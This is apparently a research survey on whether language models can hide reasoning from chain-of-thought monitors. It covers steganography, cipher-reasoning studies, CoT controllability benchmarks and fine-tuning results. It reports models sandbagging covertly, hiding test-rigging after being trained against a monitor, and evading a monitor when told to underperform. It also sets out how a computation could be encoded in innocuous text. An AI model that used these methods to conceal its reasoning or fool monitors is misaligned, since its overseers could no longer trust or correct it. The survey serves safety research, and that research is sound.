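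Steganographic reasoning could greatly increase how much hidden thinking a model can do. Roger and Greenblatt observe that a model without a hidden scratchpad can perform only about as many consecutive steps of secret thought as it has layers before it must write something in the open. If it can hide reasoning in that text, the limit becomes, in principle, the number of layers multiplied by the number of tokens. A hypothetical model with 100 layers writing 1,000 tokens could then perform 100,000 steps instead of 100. A real scheme would probably fall far short of this, since ordinary-looking text has limited room for hidden information, but the potential gain is why people worry about disguised reasoning even though a model can already do some thinking silently.

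The comparison with AlphaGo only partly supports Roger and Greenblatt's reply, which depends heavily on its "if". A slightly better Go player wins slightly more games, so training rewards each small improvement, but it may not reward half a hidden scratchpad. A model that records the coin in its packing list but never reads the record back has gained no accuracy, and has probably made its packing list a little worse.

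Baker and colleagues give another reason to expect RL to favour plain language. Because models begin from human text, they argue, the chains of thought that help most in reaching a correct answer are likely to be in human language and about the task. Suppose a programming agent can either fix the code or rig the tests. Once it has written that the problem looks hard and that it might skip some tests, rigging becomes more likely than fixing the code (P(rig | chain of thought) > P(fix | chain of thought)). If rigging earns reward, RL strengthens both the rigging and the plain statement of intent that helped bring it about. A disguised statement would presumably have no such effect on a model that had never seen anyone act on one.

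The corpus may thus leave models unskilled at concealment, because it contains few examples of hidden reasoning, and also make plain reasoning their default, because it contains many examples of that. Only the first claim is the scarcity hypothesis. A model could be able to hide its reasoning and seldom do it, so the observation that models usually think in readable English is weak evidence for scarcity. The default also may not last. Korbak and colleagues warn that much larger amounts of RL on outcomes alone might pull chains of thought away from legible language, and they cite earlier experiments in which language models drifted in this way.

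### An uneven shortage

Human writing contains many examples of concealment. People give false reasons in resignation letters, companies call layoffs "restructuring" in press releases, and characters in novels say one thing while wanting another, often with a narrator who explains the difference. Training text therefore includes omission in many kinds of writing, frequently alongside the real motive, so omission should be easy for models if skill at hiding comes from examples.

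Encoded reasoning also has some precedent, in private shorthand and in algebra, where people calculate with arbitrary letters. Steganographic messaging appears in acrostics, spy stories, and puzzle books that print the solution at the back. But people almost never compute inside a cover text, because they can work something out in their heads or on paper that nobody else sees, and write the innocent letter afterwards. A language model can't do this on a hard problem, because the only place it can work is the text that the monitor reads.

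The scarcity hypothesis is mainly a claim about steganographic reasoning. It gives no reason to expect models to struggle with omission, so evidence that a model has learned to stop mentioning its motives does not count against it. The ordering of these kinds of hidden reasoning by how often they appear in human writing is a judgement, and experiments have to show whether models' abilities follow the same order.

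### What should be true if scarcity is the limit

If the scarcity hypothesis is right, models should handle codes that are common in their training text much better than equally simple codes that are rare. If a model does about as well with a code nobody has ever used, that would cast serious doubt on the hypothesis's central claim.

A concealment demonstration is a training text that contains reasoning in progress but hides it from a reader. If models lack only such examples, a modest number of them, supplied through SFT, should quickly teach models to hide their reasoning. Roger and Greenblatt showed that this kind of teaching is possible when they used examples to teach GPT-3.5-Turbo one simple scheme. It is harder to say how many examples a model would need to learn to hide a full computation. If it needs far more than it does for other unfamiliar skills, something besides scarcity is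 holding it back.

If the scarcity hypothesis is right, reinforcement learning should stall for lack of a first success. As Schulz and colleagues put it, RL has to discover a behaviour before it can reinforce it. If a single attempt has probability p of containing a working hidden computation, the model will need about 1/p attempts to produce one. The computation has at least two parts: writing the running result into the cover text and reading it back. If each appeared by chance once in 1,000 attempts, independently of the other, both would appear together once in a million. These numbers are only illustrative, but the odds get worse with every further part that has to be in place before any reward arrives. A hint, or a reward for partial progress, should therefore make a large difference. An unaided model that finds its own scheme in a short training run would be strong evidence against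 the hypothesis.

Finally, if missing examples are the cause, adding them to the training text should change behaviour. Developers could make models better at hiding their reasoning by including such examples, or keep them worse at it by filtering the examples out. Roger and Greenblatt mention in passing that the most sensitive research on steganography could stay out of training data. The kind of text matters, because an article stating that monitors read chains of thought contains no hidden reasoning. It might give a model a reason to hide something without making it any better at hiding.

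### Rival explanations

Schulz and colleagues note that nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model, but scarcity is only one possible explanation. Another is that current training may give models little reason to hide anything. The usual RL for reasoning models rewards only the final answer, so a model gains nothing by disguising its reasoning. If so, the absence of hidden reasoning doesn't show that models are incapable of it, and it could appear soon after developers start to penalise what models write. When Baker and colleagues did this, their model kept cheating but stopped writing about it, though this was omission rather than steganography. The pressure can also arise by accident. Korbak and colleagues point out that training a model's final answers to look good may also affect its chain of thought, because the same weights often help to produce both.

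Models may also hide their reasoning poorly because they have little control over their chains of thought (CoT). CoT controllability is how often a model obeys instructions about the form or content of its own chain of thought, such as an instruction to write only in lower case. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) reports scores from 0.1% to 15.4% for frontier models. A model that cannot keep to lower case while it thinks is unlikely to manage to hide its reasoning in a packing list with a coin in it. OpenAI states that it does not yet understand why the scores are so low. Scarcity could be part of the reason, since people seldom write out their private thoughts to somebody else's specification, so the two explanations may overlap.

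The explanation hardest to reconcile with scarcity is that the task is too much for one pass through the network. At each relevant token, a model that reasons steganographically has to recover the previous result from the text, compute the next one, encode it, and write something sensible about the cover topic. Messaging and encoded reasoning each involve only some of these steps. Schulz and colleagues suggest that the difficulty lies in doing them all at once, a hypothesis their experiments were not designed to test. The two explanations differ on how much demonstrations should help. Correct examples remove the need to search for a scheme, so they should remove most of the difficulty if scarcity is the only cause. If the problem is how much the model must do in a single pass, learning should stay slow even with perfect examples to copy, and should go faster on cover texts that need little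 attention.

The two accounts also lead to different predictions. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and it falls as developers build stronger base models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links lower perplexity, and some changes of architecture, to better reasoning without any chain of thought. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. A model that can do more in one pass needs to write down less of its reasoning, and it may also have more capacity to do a hidden task and a cover task at the same time. If so, ordinary progress in predicting text would weaken the limit even if no new examples of hidden reasoning were added to the training text.

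## How skill with coded text follows its frequency in the corpus

Examples of hidden reasoning are too scarce to count, but researchers can count examples of ciphers and test whether models do better with common codes than with equally simple rare ones. Shift ciphers suit this test well. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so a shift of 3 turns "cat" into "fdw". The reader decodes it by counting back the same number of places. The same procedure undoes all 25 possible shifts, so a person who can read a shift of 3 can also read a shift of 2.

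People use some of these shifts far more than others. Forum users post spoilers and puzzle hints in the 13-letter shift, known as rot-13, so that nobody reads them by accident. Writers who explain ciphers favour a shift of 3, because Julius Caesar used it, and a shift of 1, because it is the simplest example. The other 22 shifts are rare. Text in any shift looks like gibberish, so reasoning written this way would be encoded rather than steganographic. Results with shift ciphers therefore bear only indirectly on reasoning disguised as ordinary text, such as a packing list.

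### Common and rare shifts

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) counted how often each shift appears in C4, a large public collection of web text. They used C4 as a stand-in for the training data of OpenAI's models, which is undisclosed. Rot-13 was about 60 times as common as a shift of 2. They then took 100 ordinary sentences from a news site, enciphered them with every shift from 1 to 25, and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode them. Each prompt named the shift and gave an example, and the models answered without a chain of thought.

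GPT-3.5 decoded 21% of the rot-13 sentences and none at any other shift. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and under 3% on each of the remaining 22. It scored 82% on a shift of 1 and 76% on a shift of 3, but only 2% on a shift of 2. Its wrong answers were often fluent; with a shift of 8, it turned a remark that there might be another reason into advice to think and then be silent.

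Rot-13 appears in C4 far more often than any other shift, yet GPT-4 decoded shifts of 1 and 3 more accurately. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may contain a different mix of documents from C4, since rot-13 appears mostly on forums and the other two shifts mostly in texts that explain ciphers. If so, the kind of text may matter as well as the amount. An explanation usually prints the plain message beside the coded one, while a forum post in rot-13 leaves the reader to decode it. That would make it harder to predict a model's skill from raw counts, but it is consistent with the scarcity hypothesis, because a passage of hidden reasoning would normally appear without its plain version too.

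The pattern extends beyond ciphers. McCoy and colleagues also gave GPT-4 common and rare versions of other small tasks:

| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forming an acronym | from first letters | 76% | from second letters | 3% |
| Applying a formula | 9/5 x + 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | 7/5 x + 31 | 0% |
| Encoding a sentence | Pig Latin | 39% | an invented variant | 13% |
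| Sorting words | alphabetical order | 80% | reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

Sorting also provided a check. Mentions of alphabetical order are about 150 times as common in web text as mentions of reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order are mentioned about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% when sorting numbers in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so reversing an order is not especially hard for the model in itself.

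### Memory, guesswork and slips in counting

These models had to answer immediately, and might have worked out the rare shifts with a chain of thought. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy tested this in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) by asking GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 to decode single seven-letter words one letter at a time. Some were real words, such as "mariner", and others were nonsense, such as "xcbrouw". GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts without written steps, but averaged 32% with them.

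To explain the remaining errors, Prabhakar and colleagues separated the influences of memory, probability and noise. A model that relies on memory should do better on common shifts, and one that relies on probability should do better when the answer is a likely word. If a model actually counts through the alphabet, and noise can cause an error at each step, accuracy should fall as the number of steps rises. A shift of k takes min(k, 26 − k) steps, because the model can count back k places or forward 26 − k.

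Suppose, for illustration, that each step succeeds 99% of the time. The probability of decoding a seven-letter word correctly is then 0.99^7, or about 93%, for a shift of 1, and 0.99^91, or about 40%, for a shift of 13, which takes 13 steps per letter. If noise were the only factor, accuracy would be lowest at 13. Accuracy did fall as shifts grew towards 12 and recover towards 25, but it jumped at 13. Memory, probability and noise each had a significant effect on GPT-4's accuracy in a regression that included all the factors.

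The jump in scores at a shift of 13 is better evidence about frequency than the high scores at a shift of 1, which is both common and easy. Rot-13 needs the most counting of any shift, so its only obvious advantage is how often people use it. With likely words, GPT-4 wrote at least one wrong letter but still gave the right word in 55% of rot-13 cases, against 34% for a shift of 4. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that it could sometimes recall the answer directly from the coded word.

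They also replaced the letters with numbers, keeping the arithmetic the same, and GPT-4 became nearly perfect. It could reason well enough to decode any shift but lacked fluency with the alphabet. Under the scarcity hypothesis, hidden reasoning is limited in roughly the same way, and a model may be able to do every part of a calculation but still fail when it has to do it in an unfamiliar form.

### Reading old ciphers with new models

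Training on long chains of thought soon made a cipher's rarity matter less. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated the tests on o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. With ordinary sentences, o1 decoded a rare shift of 12 about as well as rot-13. The gap returned when the hidden sentences were unlikely strings of words. Even where accuracy was nearly identical, o1 used far more tokens on the rare shift, so it largely made up for the shift's rarity by reasoning for longer.

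Models in 2025 still failed at harder ciphers. *CipherBank*, a set of 2,358 decryption problems, found large gaps in the abilities of o1 and DeepSeek-R1. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that models without reasoning training exactly recovered at most 1% of messages encrypted with the Vigenère cipher, where the shift changes from letter to letter. That test capped answers at 1,536 tokens, which left little room for trial and error.

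By autumn 2026 the situation was very different. AFP reported in October, in The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), that an engineer, Carter Church, had used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read a coded 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The model broke the letter's two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters in six hours. Church needed to know very little about codebreaking, and said that "what AI mostly brings is persistence". Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, said that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

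A cipher made for one army's letters is almost certainly rare in a pretraining corpus, so GPT-6 Astra should have failed if skill depended only on having seen the particular code. But the corpus contains plenty of writing about how to break codes by counting symbols, guessing a likely word, testing the guess and trying another. A model that can apply these methods in plain language for hours can make up for never having seen the cipher itself.

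However, a model can do some of this work outside its written reasoning. Schneier (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message*, quotes an account of how the same model broke a message from the German wartime cipher machine. It picked a promising message, guessed that a repeated place name appeared in it, and wrote software to simulate the machine and search for the key. Programs do the counting without mistakes, and *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* found that running code beat reasoning in words by 31.6 percentage points on a set of 40 algorithmic tasks.

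In a test described in *Rashid* (2026), GPT-5.1 could not solve a substitution cipher, which swaps each letter for another throughout, when the underlying language was also unknown. It failed even with the necessary steps spelled out. *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI* reports that GPT-5.2, by contrast, could do most of the work of reading old postcards written in simple ciphers. Tomokiyo expects some ciphers on the list to remain unsolved for years because there is less relevant data to help solve them. Rarity therefore still makes coded text harder for models, but a model that can reason at length can often overcome the difficulty.

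### Reading a code and thinking in it

The Napoleonic letter is not evidence that GPT-6 Astra could also think in Napoleonic cipher. When a model reads a code, only the input is in code, so it can write in plain English that the third symbol is probably an E and revise that guess later. When it thinks in a code, it must write each intermediate result in the unfamiliar form and understand it when reading it back, without working out the translation in plain text. The model o1 compensated for rarity by doing more plain reasoning, but a model that hides its reasoning cannot do this.

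Some decoding can take place inside the network. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) gave six models tasks with some of the text encoded in a new substitution cipher, which they could work out only from examples in the prompt. The models did slightly better when the substitution was consistent and reversible than when it was not, so they were extracting something from the code.

In *All Code, No Thought*, Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026) compared models' ability to translate ciphered text with their ability to reason in it. They prompted and fine-tuned up to ten models to solve mathematics problems while reasoning in each of 28 ciphers. Accuracy could drop sharply even in ciphers that the models translated accurately into English. Frontier models reasoned well in rot-13 but struggled in lesser-known ciphers. Across ciphers, the ability to reason correlated with how common the cipher is in pretraining data.

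Comparing coded reasoning with no written reasoning is more informative, because a code that doesn't improve on direct answers is useless to the model even if it hides the reasoning well. In a summary of the same study, Guo reports that coded reasoning beat direct answers only for very simple ciphers. It brought no gain for moderately difficult ciphers, although the models could translate them. Guo adds that the experiments don't rule out that other encodings might suit language models better.

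Prabhakar and colleagues had seen something similar in an extreme form when they told GPT-4 to go through the usual decoding steps but write an asterisk in place of each letter it worked out. Accuracy fell to about the level of answering directly, and it stayed there when they explicitly told the model to think of the letter without writing it. GPT-4 needed its intermediate results written out, and text of the right length and format could not replace them.

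### Thinking in another language

A similar but milder constraint appears when models reason in foreign languages, even though they don't need to hide anything. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested open reasoning models on problems in 11 languages. When told to think in a given language, the models often reverted to English or Chinese, the two most common languages in their training data. Starting the chain of thought with a sentence in the requested language mostly prevented this. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, it raised how often a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 thought in the right language from 46% to 98%, but lowered its accuracy from about 26% to 17%. On much easier school mathematics, accuracy rose slightly, from 70.2% to 71.7%.

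Models seem to lose less accuracy when they reason in a language that is common in their training text. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that models forced to reason in languages with plenty of training text usually stayed within one or two points of their normal scores, but did substantially worse in languages with little. Code is also common in training text, and *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* found that writing intermediate steps as code, without running it, changed accuracy by only 0.15 points.

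Such gaps can close with relatively few examples. In *Building Multilingual Bridges*, Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model of 3.35 billion parameters on English reasoning mixed with translated reasoning in 44 other languages, with fewer than 5,000 examples for most of those languages. The model then reasoned in the language of the question more than 93% of the time across 60 languages, including some for which it had seen no reasoning examples, and its performance stayed strong. So a shortage of reasoning examples in a given form need not limit models permanently.

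The model had already learned these languages in pretraining, though, and its later training included about 4.9 million ordinary examples in 67 of them. To reason in Swahili, for example, it had to combine two things it could already do. By contrast, a model has little fluency to build on when it writes in an obscure cipher, and even less when it disguises a calculation as a holiday list.

### What a correlation with frequency can show

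Common codes are often common because they are easy. In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) concluded that models can decrypt messages only when the encryption method occurs in their pretraining text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.99 out of 1 on harmless messages in Caesar's cipher and 0.07 on messages in Bacon's cipher, a simple scheme that few people use. But Bacon's cipher also turns a message into nearly eight times as many tokens. A model might fail because it has rarely seen the scheme or because the text has become so long and strange, and the scores can't separate these explanations.

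Programming raises the same problem. *EsoLang-Bench* tested frontier models in five odd programming languages that have between 1,000 and 100,000 times less training data than Python. Models that scored 85–95% on standard coding tests scored 0–11% in these. Examples in the prompt made no significant difference, but feedback from running the programs helped. The languages need the same basic operations as ordinary ones, but their inventors made several of them awkward on purpose. One consists entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Python programmers would do badly in these languages too.

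Rot-13 is especially important to the argument because it is both common and laborious, and models still do unusually well on it. Together with the sorting results, this is good evidence that frequency itself improves performance. It does not show how large the effect is for other codes, and C4 is only a guess at GPT-4's training data.

The cipher studies above measured how often ciphers already appeared in the corpus. A cleaner test would be to insert one invented cipher at different rates into the pretraining text of otherwise identical models, then compare how well they read it and reason in it. Guo and colleagues varied the amount of fine-tuning data and found that skill at reasoning in cipher grew slowly as the data increased.

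Even a real effect of frequency would not settle whether the limit comes from scarce examples or from how much a model can compute in a single pass through the network, because practice may reduce the computation a code requires. A model that has seen rot-13 many thousands of times can perhaps convert a word almost automatically, leaving most of the pass free for the mathematics, while a rare cipher uses up computation that the problem needs. Both explanations would then be partly right, and a model could overcome the limit through either more practice with the code or more computation per token.

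## How well models control their own chain of thought

A model could evade a monitor without using a cipher, by keeping a few revealing words out of its reasoning or writing about something harmless while it settles on an answer. CoT controllability measures whether models can control their reasoning in ways like these on request. Scores were very low until 2026, when they rose steeply in OpenAI's newest models.

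### What the test measures

Chen, McCarthy and colleagues (2026) built the main test, CoT-Control, with OpenAI and describe it in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*. Each of its 14,076 tasks pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning. For example, a model might have to solve a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome" in its chain of thought. Other instructions require the model to add something, such as a given word after every sentence, or to change its style, such as by writing only in lower case. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

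Near misses count as failures. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B failed in one case because of a single capital letter in reasoning that was otherwise all lower case. This strictness makes some sense, because a monitor may need only one incriminating sentence, but it also makes scores depend heavily on the length of the reasoning. Suppose a model breaks a letter-case rule at an average of one token in every 1,000. It will get through 1,000 tokens without a mistake about 37% of the time (0.999^1,000), but through 5,000 tokens less than 1% of the time.

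OpenAI reports that models often remarked in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, and then kept breaking it. The low scores were therefore not due to misunderstanding. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised its score by at most four percentage points. Chen and colleagues searched automatically for prompts that would increase control, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

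Larger models scored higher, although the gains shrank as size increased. Scores fell when models reasoned for longer or faced harder problems. They were also lower when the model needed its chain of thought to answer correctly, so the reasoning most useful to a monitor was also the hardest to control.

### Training on 240 examples

In an April 2026 research note, Nishimura-Gasparian and Neev Parikh tested how easily training could raise these scores. They fine-tuned four open reasoning models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. They took the training instructions from ReasonIF, a different test of the same ability.

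To make each training example, the researchers let the model solve a problem normally, then edited its reasoning to obey an instruction. For some instructions, they only had to capitalise every letter, delete the commas or add a disclaimer at the end. For others, another model translated or shortened the text. The original model then learned to imitate the edited version.

After training on 240 examples, or roughly 100,000 to 300,000 tokens, average compliance on CoT-Control rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. The GPT-OSS models gained more than the Qwen models. The largest gains were in writing in a given letter case, avoiding certain words and adding specified sentences. The larger models had better control before training and perhaps gained slightly more from it, though four models are too few to be sure. Asking the GPT-OSS models for more reasoning effort generally lowered compliance both before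 and after training.

The two tests overlap, since both include an instruction to reason in capitals. Leaving that instruction out of CoT-Control reduces the average gain only from 5.9 to 5.0 percentage points, but the remaining tasks include a similar one, writing in lower case. The gain in avoiding particular words is more impressive, because the most similar instruction in the training data was to avoid commas.

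When told to put "meow" between its words, the fine-tuned GPT-OSS-120B did so but produced no coherent reasoning, so this gain in compliance was useless. When told not to think about the question, it worked through the question anyway, while the original model had tried to think about other things. Across all the tasks, fine-tuning had a mixed effect on accuracy.

Nishimura-Gasparian suggests that the fine-tuning brought out a latent ability rather than teaching a new one. This is plausible, since the models could already write in capitals and 240 examples are very few. But the result also fits the scarcity hypothesis, which predicts that a modest number of examples will help quickly. Either way, the trained models still failed more than nine times out of ten.

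### From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

The practical concern in the note is that ordinary training could raise controllability by accident. As evidence, it cites OpenAI's scores, which rose from 2.6% for GPT-5 to 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2. Nobody has established why. Chen and colleagues pass on one suggestion that GPT-5.1 learned to adjust how long it thinks and, in doing so, gained some wider control over its reasoning.

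Since GPT-5.4, OpenAI has reported controllability in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. The scores are for reasoning of a particular length, which changes from card to card. The figures for GPT-5.4 come from The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, and the later ones come from OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

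| Length of reasoning | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lengths together | 15.4% | – | – | – | – | – |
| 10,000 characters | 0.2% | 0.3% | – | – | – | – |
| 50,000 characters | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% | – | – | – |
| About 5,000 tokens | – | 0.7% | 0.4% | 1.3% | – | – |
| 750 to 1,250 tokens | – | – | 1.7% | 16.1% | 23.2% | 60.9% |

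Only figures in the same row are comparable, because OpenAI changed how it reported the score. That change is why GPT-5.2 has 15.4% in one row and 0.2% in another. Differences of a few tenths of a point probably mean little, since GPT-5.2 appears to do better at 50,000 characters than at 10,000, even though longer reasoning should be harder to control. The differences in the bottom row are far too large to dismiss this way. UK AISI ran its own test and also found a large rise, from 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 93% for GPT-6 Astra, though Astra's control still weakened over longer reasoning.

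In one of OpenAI's examples, a problem about fast-moving particles came with an instruction to alternate between capital and small letters in the reasoning. GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning on how, or whether, to obey, and then broke the rule. Astra alternated from the first letter and did the calculation that way. In another example, the model had to say which official had been called the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about anything except the question. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near the window, and then gave the right answer.

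In the second example, Astra only has to recall the official, and nothing about the mug helps it do that. The chain of thought therefore contributes nothing to the answer and is almost certainly not steganographic reasoning, although it looks like it.

Figures for other developers' models come from outside testers. Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 controlled its chain of thought 2.7% of the time. Nishimura-Gasparian tested a range of open models, including several from the Qwen and Kimi families, and found that GPT-OSS-120B and two Qwen3 models had the most control over their chains of thought overall. All of these models are older than Astra, so the figures do not show whether Astra is unusual among its current rivals.

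### The thinking channel and the output

A reasoning model works on a problem in a thinking channel, which users often can't see, and then gives its answer in the visible output. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions about its output 61.9% of the time and instructions about its thinking 2.7% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair because a model has usually done the hard part of the problem before it writes its answer.

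It is fairer to have the model reason in both places. *Can Reasoning Models Obfuscate Reasoning?* (2025) did this with harmless instructions and found that models still followed them less reliably in the thinking channel, although the gap was small for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

*The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* (2026) extends the comparison to concealment, using six open and proprietary models. In one experiment, models could sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test. When Claude Sonnet 4 knew it was being monitored, it sandbagged covertly 47% of the time if it reasoned in the output, but only 8% of the time if it reasoned in the thinking channel. The difference arose because models reasoning in the output were better at not stating their intentions explicitly. In another experiment, models received hints about the answer, and their use of a hint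 was much harder to detect from reasoning in the output than from reasoning in the thinking channel.

The two kinds of reasoning also differ in how much the model talks to itself, checks its work and backtracks. For some models, one or two such features were enough to tell the two kinds apart more than 90% of the time. An experimenter who studies only visible reasoning could therefore overestimate how well a model can hide things in its private thinking.

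### Why the thinking channel is harder to control

Claude Sonnet 4 has the same pretraining whichever channel it writes in. If it had never learned to leave out a motive, it should have done equally badly in both channels. A shortage of examples in the pretraining text therefore can't explain the gap between them by itself.

A shortage of examples might still affect where a model applies its skill. Human writing includes a lot of text polished for a reader, such as advertisements, legal letters and school essays, but people rarely polish their rough work. If a model treats its thinking channel as rough work, it may not use the skills it has for polished text there. In that case, it would be failing to transfer a skill it already has, and a little training might fix that.

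Post-training, the training that follows pretraining, is a more direct explanation. Developers reward models for following instructions in their answers but usually don't grade the chain of thought, so models get almost no practice at controlling it. Reinforcement learning (RL) may also reduce the control they have. OpenAI tracked a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, through RL on mathematics and found that the controllability of its chain of thought fell more than tenfold. Chen and colleagues found that controllability also fell after reasoning training in four model families.

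The quick gains from 240 examples fit this account, and Claude's history may fit it too. In a discussion of the results, one of the researchers, speaking from outside Anthropic, guessed that Sonnet 3.7 scored well because Anthropic had put training pressure on its chain of thought, and that later Claude models scored worse because Anthropic had stopped. The researcher thought that longer RL could also have lowered the later scores.

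GPT-6 Astra's controllability is harder to explain because it rose during RL. OpenAI is fairly confident that it applied no significant direct grading to Astra's chain of thought and that architecture changes didn't cause the rise. Scarcity of examples doesn't explain the rise either, since it came after pretraining. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model trained on the same types of data, reached only 23.2% controllability, compared with 60.9% for Astra.

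Controllability rose together with the ability to work without any chain of thought, which is the best clue to why it rose. UK AISI estimated that Astra could solve competition mathematics problems with a time horizon of 30.9 minutes in a single forward pass, against 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure for Astra may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data. A model that relies less on its chain of thought has more freedom to control what it writes there, such as by using capitals or writing about a desk. This would also explain why models have less control when they need the chain of thought to reach the answer. But the evidence so far is only a correlation, and some broader improvement could have caused both changes.

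Low scores might also reflect indifference. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, asks why a model should care what a user wants from its private reasoning. If older models didn't care, their low scores were never good evidence that they couldn't hide things. GPT-5.5's debates about whether to obey give this some support. Indifference is probably part of the explanation for some models, but it doesn't account for failures that came after a model started to comply. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, began one chain of thought in alternating case and then drifted back to normal writing.

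### Whether formatting predicts concealment

Chen and colleagues test models with harmless instructions, such as to think in capital letters, because current models seldom have a reason to hide anything, which makes real concealment difficult to test. They also argue that a model that can't avoid using a single word in its chain of thought is unlikely to be able to hide a secret task from a monitor.

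This argument is reasonable, but concealment can be easier than formatting. Writing in alternating case requires attention to every letter, whereas a model can hide a motive by not mentioning it. Nishimura-Gasparian acknowledges that a model might also control its reasoning to pursue its own goal, even if no user instruction could make it do so. When Baker and colleagues trained a model against a monitor, the model stopped writing about its cheating without being instructed to.

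The fine-tuning study can't settle the matter because it did not measure monitorability. A model that gets better at avoiding commas may be just as easy to monitor as before. Testing this would require giving both the fine-tuned and original models something to hide, then comparing how often a monitor catches each.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra provide more direct evidence. OpenAI instructed Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge without getting caught. A monitor reading only the chain of thought detected nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors, but less than 11% of Astra's. In a separate test, Astra sometimes evaded this kind of monitor and GPT-6 Sol did not. OpenAI thinks this is probably because GPT-6 Sol has less control over its chain of thought. The models with less control concealed less, but these are only three models from one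 developer, and they differ in many other ways.

The match does not hold when the task requires substantial work. OpenAI gave Astra mathematics problems that it needs between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and told it to solve them secretly during a programming job. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that had access to both its reasoning and its actions detected this every time. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always failed some problems as side tasks that it could usually solve as its main task.

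Astra can therefore calculate in a strange format, and it can write about something irrelevant when it has nothing to calculate. Steganographic reasoning would require it to do both at once, by encoding the calculation in the description of the desk, and OpenAI has found no sign that it can. A high score on CoT-Control is a good reason to worry that a model could leave reasoning out of its chain of thought, but so far we have learned little from such scores about whether a model can hide a computation that it needs to write down.

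## What demonstrations can teach: messages, codes and hidden computation

If models are bad at hiding their reasoning only because they have seen no examples of it, training them on examples should make them better at it. Researchers have tried this with large numbers of examples generated by programs. Models quickly learned to hide messages and to reason in simple codes. They were much slower to learn to do calculations within text about something else, and some never learned. The exception was text that left them plenty of arbitrary choices to make.

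### A hidden value in an opening sentence

Roger and Greenblatt ran an early experiment of this kind on GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023. They trained the model to express political opinions that matched each user's, which required working out whether the user was liberal or conservative. The user's biography gave only a birth year and a remark that the user liked or disliked the president elected when they were a certain age. The model had to add that age to the birth year, recall who won that year's election, and combine the winner's party with the user's like or dislike.

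After learning from 2,000 demonstrations of answering immediately, the model matched the user's views 54% of the time. Other copies learned from 2,000 demonstrations that began with one of 18 bland sentences about weighing the question. Each sentence stood for one of the 18 presidential elections from 1952 to 2020, so the model could encode the year without writing it. These copies matched the user's views 80% of the time on average.

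To test whether an opening sentence helped simply by giving the model more room to compute, Roger and Greenblatt trained another copy on openings picked at random. It did no better than the model that answered immediately, so the improvement came from the information in the choice of sentence. In two of the six training runs, however, the model failed to learn to use the scheme accurately. If those two stayed at about 54%, the other four must have averaged about 93%.

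*artkpv's shortform*, a forum survey of this literature, objects that the experiment demonstrates storage rather than hidden reasoning, because the model works out one fact, looks up the sentence that stands for it, and retrieves the fact later. The objection is mostly right. The experiment is a minimal case of steganographic reasoning, since the model has to read back its own opening, which messaging wouldn't require. But the model hides only one result, from a fixed list of 18. To plan something secretly, a model would need a long chain of hidden results, each depending on the one before.

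### Separating hiding from computing

Schulz and colleagues built tests with such chains. A model answers an ordinary request, such as a mathematics question, while secretly tracking a value that changes at every step. It records each new value in an incidental feature of the answer, such as the formatting, and gives the final value on a separate last line. The researchers remove that line and show the rest to a monitor, GPT-5-mini, which rates it from 1 to 10 for content that seems to serve an unrelated purpose.

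The secret tasks are simple. One is essentially the coin puzzle, in which each instruction either keeps or flips a value of 0 or 1. Another is a running total that keeps only the remainder after division by 3. The hardest is a shell game, in which the model has to follow a ball hidden under one of five cups as the cups move.

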